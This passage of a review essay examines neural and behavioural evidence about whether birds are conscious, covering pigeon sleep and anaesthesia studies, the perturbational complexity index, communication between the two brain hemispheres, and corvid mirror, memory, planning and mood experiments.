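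The scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Activity was higher in REM sleep than in slow-wave sleep in most of the pallium's sensory areas, in the mesopallium and arcopallium, in much of the front part of the NCL and in parts of the amygdala. So four of the five hubs in Shanahan's map of the pigeon forebrain, all except the parahippocampal area, were at least partly more active. A workspace theorist would expect something like this if pigeons dream. But the scanner took only one image every four seconds, which is much too slow to detect ignition.

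Activity also rose in parts of the cerebellum that process touch signals from the body, including the wings, and visual flow during flight. Ungurean and colleagues find it "tempting to speculate" that the pigeons were dreaming of flying, but call this a very preliminary hypothesis. A sleeping brain might also run its flight circuits without any experience, perhaps to maintain them.

### What anaesthetics do to a bird's brain

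Van der Meij, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019, *Neurophysiology of Avian Sleep*) recorded from the hyperpallium of the same four pigeons during natural sleep and under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Isoflurane made the slow waves larger and more synchronised, but they still spread mainly through the layers that receive signals from the thalamus. Tisdale's group found that the waves were also slower under isoflurane or urethane, with most power at 1 to 1.5 waves a second, compared with 2 to 2.5 in natural sleep.

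At higher doses of isoflurane, bursts of brain activity alternate with near silence, as they do in mammals. Halothane rarely produced this pattern in the 12 hens studied in *Effects of halothane on the electroencephalogram of the chicken* (McIlhone, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2018).

Birds' responses to anaesthesia closely match those of mammals, but this is weak evidence that birds are conscious. Isoflurane acts on sleep circuits in flies too, so an animal's response to it is little help in telling whether the animal was conscious beforehand. An unresponsive animal may also still be conscious. People under ketamine can't respond to their surroundings but may be dreaming or hallucinating, so a better test would track experience rather than responsiveness.

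### The perturbational complexity index

Researchers use the perturbational complexity index, the stand-in for Φ, for this purpose. They send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record its electrical response with at least 60 electrodes on the scalp, then compress the pattern of which areas responded and when, as a computer compresses a file. If the response stays in one place, or is the same across the whole cortex, the pattern compresses to almost nothing. If the response spreads widely but differs from place to place, the pattern compresses poorly and the index is high. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* describes a scale from 0 to 1, on which researchers usually take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

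In people the index is high during waking, REM sleep and ketamine anaesthesia, and low during dreamless sleep and under other general anaesthetics. It therefore agrees with what people report afterwards, even when they were unresponsive at the time. The index is harder to check in people who never report anything. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) found values above the cutoff in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, but also in 4 of 11 who showed no sign of awareness. Those four may have been conscious and unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong.

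Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, brought the method to living rats. They replaced the magnetic pulse with a weak electric one, delivered through a wire in the motor cortex, and recorded from the surface of the brain. They also used a simpler version of the index, which breaks the response down into independent patterns and counts how often each one changes state:

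index = number of patterns × average number of changes per pattern

| Nine rats | Patterns | Changes per pattern | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 4.44 | 9.42 | 42.35 |
| Under propofol | 1.55 | 4.14 | 6.63 |

The averages in each row don't multiply exactly to the index because the researchers calculated the index separately for each rat. This version of the index has no upper limit of 1, so the 0.31 cutoff doesn't apply. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, the index fell from 45.5 in awake mice to 16.5 under isoflurane.

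Maldarelli and Güntürkün recommended in 2025 that researchers measure the index in birds during waking, non-REM sleep and anaesthesia. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement since. The experiment looks feasible, because Arena's group needed only 16 electrodes and pigeons sleep normally with electrodes implanted. If the index were high during waking and REM sleep but low during slow-wave sleep and isoflurane anaesthesia, pigeons would show the pattern that accompanies reported experience in people. Gutfreund's objection to relying on human reports would still apply.

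A low value in an awake pigeon would be hard to interpret, because surface electrodes might miss activity deep in the dorsal ventricular ridge, and a pulse in one half of the brain might hardly reach the other.

### Two loosely connected halves

In people, the corpus callosum, a thick band of about 200 million fibres, joins the two hemispheres of the cortex. *Evolution and development of interhemispheric connections in the vertebrate forebrain* (Suárez, Gobius and Richards, 2014) reports that only placental mammals have one. Birds rely on smaller links, chiefly the anterior commissure. *Multi-channel recordings reveal age-related differences* explains that most areas of the bird pallium send no fibres to the opposite hemisphere, and that a small group of neurons in the arcopallium and amygdala carries signals between the hemispheres. In zebra finches, activity was about half as closely coordinated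 between the hemispheres as within one.

The difference was larger in Tisdale's sleeping pigeons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of slow waves at two places in the same half of the brain was about 0.6. It was 0.12 between the left and right hyperpallium and 0.01 between the left and right mesopallium. Distance may explain some of the difference, since the electrodes within each half were 2 millimetres apart and the two over the mesopallium were 8 millimetres apart.

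Each half of the brain also has its own view, because nearly all the fibres from each eye cross to the opposite side and a pigeon's eyes point sideways. So a bird might have two streams of experience, one in each half. But lacking a corpus callosum is not enough to establish this, since kangaroos and other marsupials also lack one and few people would say a kangaroo contains two subjects.

### Sleeping with one half at a time

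Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight*, fitted great frigatebirds with small recorders before they left their nests in the Galápagos to hunt over the Pacific. The 14 birds flew for up to 10 days at a time and slept for an average of only 0.69 hours a day, almost always at night and in bouts of about 12 seconds. To measure how one-sided this sleep was, the researchers compared the power of the slow waves in the left (L) and right (R) hyperpallium:

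asymmetry = (L − R) / (L + R)

Sleep counted as asymmetric if this value was at least 0.3 in either direction, and as one-sided if it was at least 0.6, meaning one half of the brain had at least four times the slow-wave power of the other. About a third of the birds' slow-wave sleep in flight was one-sided, compared with about an eighth on land. When the halves differed, the birds usually circled towards the side of the eye connected to the more wakeful half, presumably to see where they were going.

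Frigatebirds also slept with both halves of the brain at once while flying. Soaring in a circle therefore doesn't require the hyperpallium to be awake, which is another reason not to infer experience from skilled movement alone.

One half of a bird's brain is rarely fully asleep while the other is fully awake. When the pigeons in Ungurean's scanner opened only the left eye, the right entopallium became active, as expected. When they opened only the right eye, both entopallia became active, the left more strongly. The half connected to an open eye can also keep producing some slow waves.

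If strong slow waves rule out experience, a frigatebird in one-sided sleep experiences the world through only half its forebrain. The bird may contain two subjects, one of which is asleep, or it may be a single subject that has temporarily lost half its view. One-sided sleep, which also occurs in dolphins and fur seals, is consistent with both possibilities.

### When the halves disagree

Researchers can teach each half of a pigeon's brain something different by covering one eye at a time. Manns, Otto and Salm (2021), in *Pigeons show how meta-control enables decision-making in an ambiguous world*, trained 12 pigeons to pick out pictures of cats with one eye and pictures of dogs with the other. They then uncovered both eyes and made the birds choose between a cat and a dog. Seven pigeons consistently followed one half of the brain with familiar pictures, and nine did so with new ones. The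 dominant half had not learned its task any better than the other. Psychologists call this control by one half metacontrol, and they have also found it in people and monkeys.

*Dynamics and development of interhemispheric conflict solving in pigeons* (Manns, Haselhuhn and Freund, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 20 pigeons learned a different set of colours with each eye. The pigeons then saw combinations of a colour that one hemisphere had learned to peck and one that the other had learned to avoid. With both eyes open, one hemisphere dominated in 13 pigeons. This dominance took practice to develop, since only six pigeons showed it in the first session.

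When the researchers then covered one eye, most pigeons kept favouring the same half of the brain as before, even when that half had no direct view of the colours. The researchers had expected each pigeon to follow what it had learned with the uncovered eye. Manns and colleagues infer that the two halves communicate much more than researchers had thought.

Alternatively, each half of the brain could have picked up the other's preferences earlier, when the pigeons met these combinations in 16 sessions with both eyes open. In either case, something the pigeon first learned with one eye came to influence what it did with the other.

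The 2025 paper also cites earlier work in which pigeons combined information from both halves of the brain to solve problems. Pigeons from eggs kept in the dark did this less well, so the cooperation depends partly on light reaching the embryo. Transfer between the eyes can fail in mammals too. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* reviews experiments in which surgeons cut the crossing between the optic nerves of cats and monkeys, so that each eye sent signals to only one half of the brain. Some animals learned to tell a shape from its mirror image with one eye but chose the wrong one with the other eye, and others showed no transfer.

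### One subject, two, or partial unity

The nearest human comparison is with people who have had their corpus callosum cut to treat severe epilepsy. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others flashed words to the left of where a patient was looking, so that only the right half of the brain received them. The patient would typically deny having seen a word, yet could pick out the matching object with the left hand. In everyday life, these patients behave much like anyone else. Philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about whether these patients have one stream of experience or two.

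Birds differ from these patients because their brains developed without a corpus callosum and use other links. Still, the possible answers are the same. A pigeon that sees a hawk with its left eye and grain with its right may be one subject that sees both together, or two subjects may share its body, one that sees the hawk and another that sees the grain.

The third possibility is partial unity, in which some experiences belong together and others don't. For example, the pigeon might experience its fear together with the sight of the hawk, and also together with the sight of the grain, without experiencing the two sights together. It is hard to imagine what this would be like. Pennartz and colleagues would reject it, since they hold that experience is unified and a subject can't have separate experiences at once. But they base this on what human experience is normally like, and a bird's might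 be different.

Metacontrol is compatible with either option. A pigeon has one beak, so the two halves of its brain have to produce one action whether or not they share an experience. The pigeons in the 2025 experiment responded more slowly when the halves favoured different responses, which suggests that the halves influenced each other, but a single subject with mixed feelings would also hesitate. A more direct test would be to show each eye a picture and train the bird to report whether the two match. Success would show that information from both eyes is combined somewhere in the brain, though the bird might still not experience the pictures as one scene.

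Theories of consciousness also disagree here. If feedback within the visual areas is enough for seeing, as recurrent processing theorists think, each half could have its own visual experience. Integrated information theorists would count the halves as one conscious system only if the whole had a higher Φ than either half. For workspace theorists, the answer depends on whether ignition spreads from one half to the other. The arcopallium could allow this, because it contains two of the pigeon's five hubs and many of the neurons that connect the halves. But Shanahan and colleagues mapped only one half, so we can't tell from their map whether a pigeon has one workspace or two. To find out, researchers could show a faint square to one of a crow's eyes while recording from the NCL on both sides. A surge on both sides whenever the crow reported the square would suggest a single workspace, whereas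 a surge only on the side opposite the eye would suggest that each half has its own.

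## What the behaviour of crows, parrots and other birds adds

*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, by Birch, Schnell and Clayton, proposes five dimensions of animal experience: how unified it is, how much detail the animal perceives, how richly it experiences things as good or bad, how far its experience connects the past, present and future, and whether it has a sense of itself. A species can rank high on one dimension and low on another, so the scheme does not place animals on a single scale from less to more conscious.

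*Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, by the philosopher Walter Veit and colleagues (2025), applies the scheme to the crow family. Veit's group assume that corvids are conscious and ask what their experience is like. The behaviour they review is therefore evidence for this assumption only if someone can show that it requires conscious experience, and in most cases an unconscious process could explain it.

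### A display that pigeons see in two ways

Many birds have very fast vision. Blue tits and two species of flycatcher can still see a light flickering at around 130 flashes a second, whereas people see a steady light above about 60. Researchers have hardly measured this in corvids, but Eurasian jays can match moving objects they have just seen to videos shown at 120 frames a second. These tests measure what a bird can tell apart, and a visual system could be this fast without producing any experience. If birds do have visual experience, the results suggest that it contains rapid changes that ours lacks.

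An experiment on pigeons bears more directly on the question because the birds' responses changed while the display stayed the same. The display has four small lights at the corners of a square. Two lights at opposite corners flash together, then the other two, repeatedly. People see two dots jumping either from side to side or up and down, and the direction they see switches every so often. In 2000, Vetter, Haynes and Pfaff reported that pigeons' responses switch in the same way.

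Vetter, Averbeck and Stadler (2006), in *Horizontal-vertical preferences in human and pigeon visual fields*, repeated the experiment with five new birds. They first trained the pigeons on displays with only one possible direction, to peck one half of a key for horizontal movement and the other half for vertical. Once a bird was right 90 per cent of the time, they mixed in two-minute periods of the ambiguous display, during which neither answer earned food. All five pigeons switched back and forth between the two halves of the key.

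The spacing of the lights also affected the pigeons much as it affects people, who see more vertical movement when the lights are farther apart horizontally. When the horizontal gap was 2.5 times the vertical gap, one pigeon's periods of reporting horizontal movement lasted on average about a fifth as long as its periods of reporting vertical movement. When the horizontal gap was 0.4 times the vertical gap, its horizontal periods lasted more than four times as long as its vertical ones. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the birds were reporting what they saw rather than pecking at random.

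The spacing effect rules out pecking that ignores the display. It may not rule out the possibility that a pigeon changes sides because neither side is producing food, and stays longer on the side whose training display looks more like the current one. Researchers could test this by checking whether the switches follow the timing pattern typical of people who see the display flip.

Even if the pigeons' perception did flip, the flips might not involve experience. Something similar happens in fruit flies, so unless flies have experiences, a brain can alternate between two interpretations without having any. Toepfer, Wolf and Heisenberg (2018), in *Multi-stability with ambiguous visual stimuli in Drosophila orientation behavior*, surrounded tethered flies with two patterns drifting in opposite directions. The flies steered by one pattern for a while, then by the other or by their combined motion.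 Carter, van Swinderen and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual rivalry across animal species*, review recordings in which activity in a fly's brain began to shift before the fly changed course. They suggest that a basic mechanism resembling attention may be responsible.

The pigeon display could still be useful for studying the brain. Maldarelli and Güntürkün know of only two neural studies of sensory awareness in birds, both in crows with faint stimuli. With the four lights, researchers could compare two clear percepts of one display, as they do in binocular rivalry, without showing each eye a different picture.

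### Optimistic crows and pessimistic ravens

Researchers often study animals' moods with a judgement bias test. They teach the animal that one signal means a good outcome and another means a poor one, then present a signal halfway between the two. An animal that responds as if the good outcome were coming counts as optimistic. The test is based on the way people's moods affect how they judge ambiguous situations.

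McCoy, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Behave Optimistically after Using Tools*, gave a test of this kind to wild-caught New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in nature. The crows were more optimistic after using a tool, and the researchers found that the extra effort of getting food this way did not explain the difference. They think that crows enjoy using tools. In a 2019 study by Adriaense and colleagues, described by Veit and colleagues, ravens became more pessimistic after watching a companion in a bad mood, which at face value means that they had caught the companion's feelings.

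Both results show that recent events changed what the birds expected. An animal benefits from raising its expectations after a success and lowering them after a sign of trouble, whether or not it feels anything. The psychologist Jennifer Vonk suggested an explanation of this kind for the ravens, in which a raven may use how another bird is faring to predict reward or punishment. Veit and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly used judgement bias to compare living conditions and have not examined the mechanism behind it. They would like tests of other biases, such as whether a bird in a bad mood pays more attention to threats.

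Veit's group regards motivational trade-offs as perhaps the strongest behavioural evidence about feeling. For example, a hungry animal might accept a risk that it would refuse when full. To do this flexibly, it has to weigh food against danger on a common scale, and one proposal is that pleasant and unpleasant feelings provide that scale. There is almost no such evidence for corvids. In one field study of ravens, hooded crows and magpies, birds of the less dominant species were more likely to leave cover and approach an unattended carcass, perhaps because they were hungrier. The study did not control the birds' hunger or the danger they faced, so Veit's group considers this weak evidence at best.

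Social behaviour can also look more emotional than it is. Crows gather around a dead crow, call, and are wary of the place afterwards. Veit and colleagues think this looks more like a response to danger than like mourning. They add that nobody knows how crows react to the death of a bird they knew.

### Unity, memory and planning

Veit's group think other writers overstate how much birds resemble people with a severed corpus callosum, because the lower parts of a bird's brain are connected and make up a large share of it. They favour partial unity of consciousness. One piece of evidence comes from pigeons, whose retina has one region for seeing to the side and another for seeing forward and down. When pigeons learned something with the sideways region of one eye, almost none could use it with the same region of the other eye, but what they learned with the forward region did transfer. This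 shows that some visual information stays on one side of the brain, but it doesn't show whether either side experiences it.

Corvids stand out most in the dimension that concerns time. Western scrub jays hide nuts, which keep, and insects, which spoil. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found experimentally that the jays searched according to what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. A person would usually do this by recalling the occasion. But the jays needed repeated training to learn how quickly each food spoils, so they might have stored the relevant facts and applied a rule without reliving the occasion. Clayton and Dickinson therefore called the ability "episodic-like" memory.

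Researchers have since given Eurasian jays an unexpected memory test on details of a past event. Those details had never mattered before, so a jay that passes cannot have singled them out in advance and probably stored a fuller record of the event. People who take similar tests can consciously recall such details, but Veit and colleagues accept that a jay might retrieve them unconsciously. They also note that a bird's hippocampus seems to receive less input from higher areas of the pallium than a mammal's does, so if birds do experience the past, their experience may be poorer.

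Experiments on planning raise the same problem. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle and colleagues (2020) trained crows to use a stick, a hook and a stone, each of which worked in only one of three machines. A crow saw one of the machines, chose from five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and returned to the machine ten minutes after that. During training on this sequence, the crows always saw the machine that needed the stick. When the researchers switched to the other machines, three of the four crows tested changed their choice of tool to match.

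The crows could not have succeeded just by picking the tool that had earned them the most food. They must have remembered which machine they had seen and used that memory to choose. But a crow might do this by linking a remembered machine to its tool, without imagining using the tool later. Only four of the nine crows got through the initial training, so the sample was also small and selected.

### Magpies in front of a mirror

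The best-known evidence about a bird's sense of itself comes from magpies. In *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) tested five hand-raised birds. They stuck a bright or black mark on each bird's black throat feathers, where the bird could see it only in a mirror, then placed the bird in front of a mirror or a plain plate. Each magpie went through all four combinations twice.

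Two magpies, Gerti and Goldie, reached for the mark significantly more often when it was bright and there was a mirror. They stopped once they had removed it. A third bird, Schatzi, showed weaker signs, and the other two did not respond to the mark. In an extra set of trials with bright marks, there were five attempts to reach it per trial with the mirror and none without the mirror. This is good evidence that seeing the mark, not feeling it, prompted the behaviour.

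Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, tested ravens and azure-winged magpies and collected the earlier results for corvids. Of the 98 birds that took a mark test, 7 passed.

| Species | Birds that passed |
|---|---|
| Eurasian magpie | 2 of 5 in the first study, 0 of 8 in the second |
| Indian house crow | 4 of 6 in the first study, 0 of 5 in the second |
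| Clark's nutcracker | 1 of 10 |
| Carrion crow | 0 of 12 in one study, 0 of 7 in another |
| Azure-winged magpie | 0 of 7 in one study, 0 of 6 in another |
| Common raven | 0 of 10 |
| Jackdaw | 0 of 9 |
| California scrub jay | 0 of 7 |
| Hooded crow | 0 of 6 |

Neither of the two species with clear passes passed again in a second study. The second group of magpies, tested by Manuel Soler and colleagues, came from the wild, whereas Prior's were hand-raised, which might have affected their behaviour near a mirror. Low pass rates are also common in chimpanzees. Prior and colleagues cite a study of 92 chimpanzees in which only 21 clearly used a mirror to explore their bodies, and only half of those passed the mark test. But chimpanzees have passed in several studies, while the positive result for magpies comes from just two birds.

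Many birds fail the mirror mark test even though they notice marks and want to remove them. When Vanhooland's group put coloured marks where ravens and azure-winged magpies could see them directly, the birds tried to remove the marks after about half a minute on average. *Carrion crows (Corvus corone corone) fail the mirror mark test yet again* reports that carrion crows also responded to marks they could see without a mirror.

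Passing the mirror test would not settle whether magpies have conscious experiences either. A magpie might learn that the image moves whenever it moves, and use the image to guide its beak, as a driver uses a rear-view mirror. That requires the brain to match felt movements with seen ones, which it might do unconsciously. Prior and colleagues do not claim that magpies have human-like self-consciousness.

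### Roosters that do not warn their reflection

Chickens fail the mark test, but a different experiment suggests that they don't treat their reflection as an ordinary bird. A rooster that sees a hawk overhead often gives an alarm call if another chicken is present, but usually keeps quiet if alone. In *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* (2023), Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues projected a hawk's silhouette onto the ceiling three times in each condition. The 58 roosters tested in the three main conditions averaged 1.33 calls when they could see another rooster, 0.29 when alone and 0.43 when facing a mirror.

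In another condition, the researchers hid a second rooster behind the mirror. The birds still called rarely, so the smell and sound of a companion were not enough to make them call. When 18 of the roosters took the mark test, none passed.

Taken at face value, the roosters' silence in front of a mirror suggests that they recognise themselves. Maldarelli and Güntürkün make a weaker claim, that chickens and pigeons show strong signs of knowing that the image is not another member of their species. Hillemacher and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the roosters might have kept quiet because they saw the reflection as a strange bird that copies every movement.

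Another possible explanation is that roosters warn only birds that seem not to have noticed the danger. The researchers covered the companion's compartment so that it could not see the hawk, and it would therefore have carried on as normal, while the reflection reacted at the same moment as the rooster. The rooster would then call to the companion and not to the reflection, even if it took both for other roosters. Letting the companion see the hawk as well would test this.

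Pigeons also respond to whether an image matches their own movements. They can tell live video of themselves from a recording, and when the video lags by one to seven seconds, their responses change with the length of the delay. This ability is useful for controlling movement and may be a basic part of a sense of self, but it could work without the pigeon recognising itself in the image.

### Knowing what one knows

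Memory-monitoring tests examine a different kind of self-knowledge. In a typical version, an animal sees a picture and, after a delay, can take or decline a memory test. A correct answer earns a good reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a small but certain reward. If the animal can tell when it has forgotten, it should decline the tests it would have failed, and so do better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it cannot avoid.

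Vanhooland and colleagues cite three reports of metacognition in corvids. Results for pigeons have been mixed. A positive result shows that something about the state of the bird's memory affects its choice, which would be a form of access to its own mental states.

But a bird could also learn to decline the test whenever the delay has been long, without consulting its memory. Experimenters can check for this by comparing trials with equal delays. It is harder to rule out that the bird has learned to decline whenever it hesitates. Hesitation reflects a weak memory, so the bird would be monitoring its memory in a sense, but it might not feel unsure. A poor result is also only weak evidence against feeling, since an animal could be in pain without being able to judge how well it remembers a picture.

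### What is known about parrots

People often group parrots with crows as the cleverest birds, and their high neuron counts support the comparison. *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths* reports that cockatoos make tools and adjust the length, but not the width, to suit the task.

Grey parrots can find hidden food using a mirror, but they don't use mirrors to examine themselves. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* advises caution about the first finding, because birds have such a wide field of view that they may see the food directly rather than in the mirror.

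Nobody appears to have repeated the crow recordings in parrots, so the case for conscious perception in parrots depends on their brain anatomy, behaviour and relationship to other birds. Parrots are the closest living relatives of the songbirds, the group that includes crows, so the same experiment is more likely to give similar results in parrots.

A parrot's ability to copy words would not solve the problem of report. If an experimenter taught a parrot to say "yes" whenever it saw a faint square, the word would be a trained response like a crow's nod, and Gutfreund could call it a perceptual decision for the same reason.

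### From crows to pigeons and chickens

The evidence about birds comes from different species. The recordings of neural activity that tracked a bird's report come from crows. Much of the evidence on wiring, hubs, energy use and sleep comes from pigeons, and the most detailed data on cell types come from chickens. Anyone who combines these into a case for "the bird brain" is assuming that the species are alike in the ways that matter.

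Whether the findings extend to other birds depends on what consciousness requires. If feedback within the sensory areas is enough, they should extend to most birds, since even birds as distantly related as pigeons and owls have similar sensory circuits. If consciousness requires the NCL to hold a percept and make it widely available, pigeons and chickens are still good candidates, because they have an NCL too. But theirs is less subdivided than a crow's, and nobody has shown that its neurons follow what the bird reports seeing. If consciousness requires an unusually large association area, crows and parrots are better candidates than pigeons and chickens.

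Behaviour does not divide birds neatly into clever and simple species. In reversal learning, an animal learns that one of two options brings a reward, then has to change its choice when the experimenter swaps them. Veit and colleagues use reversal learning as evidence of evaluative richness, because the animal must revise how much it values each option. In some studies chickens did as well as crows, but another found that corvids did better than chickens, quails and one species of parrot. Results also depend on whether the task suits the species. Hillemacher's roosters distinguished a reflection from a companion when a hawk appeared, but showed no sign of doing so in the mark test.

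Even a reliable ranking of birds by intelligence might not match their capacity to feel. Planning, remembering hidden food and choosing the right tool are ways of using information, and being in pain does not obviously require any of them. Recurrent processing theorists go further and hold that consciousness is independent of both cognition and attention. On their view, a hen that fails every test of planning might see and feel as vividly as a crow. Global workspace theory links consciousness more closely to reasoning and memory, but it doesn't imply that a better planner has stronger feelings.

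Intelligence might still change what a feeling is like or how long it lasts. Veit and colleagues suggest that corvids, with their good memories, may go on suffering from a bad experience that other animals would forget. Intelligence might also reduce a crow's suffering, as Shriver suggests it can in people. Which effect is stronger may depend on the situation, so a crow's intelligence is a poor guide to whether it suffers more or less than a chicken.

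Controlled trade-off experiments would compare more directly how species value things. Researchers could vary how hungry a bird is and how much discomfort it must endure to reach food, then see how flexibly it balances the two. The task requires no tools, mirrors or long training, so crows, parrots, pigeons and chickens could all take part on similar terms, and a poor result would be less likely to reflect a lack of cleverness. A sceptic could still say that the birds weigh food against discomfort unconsciously.
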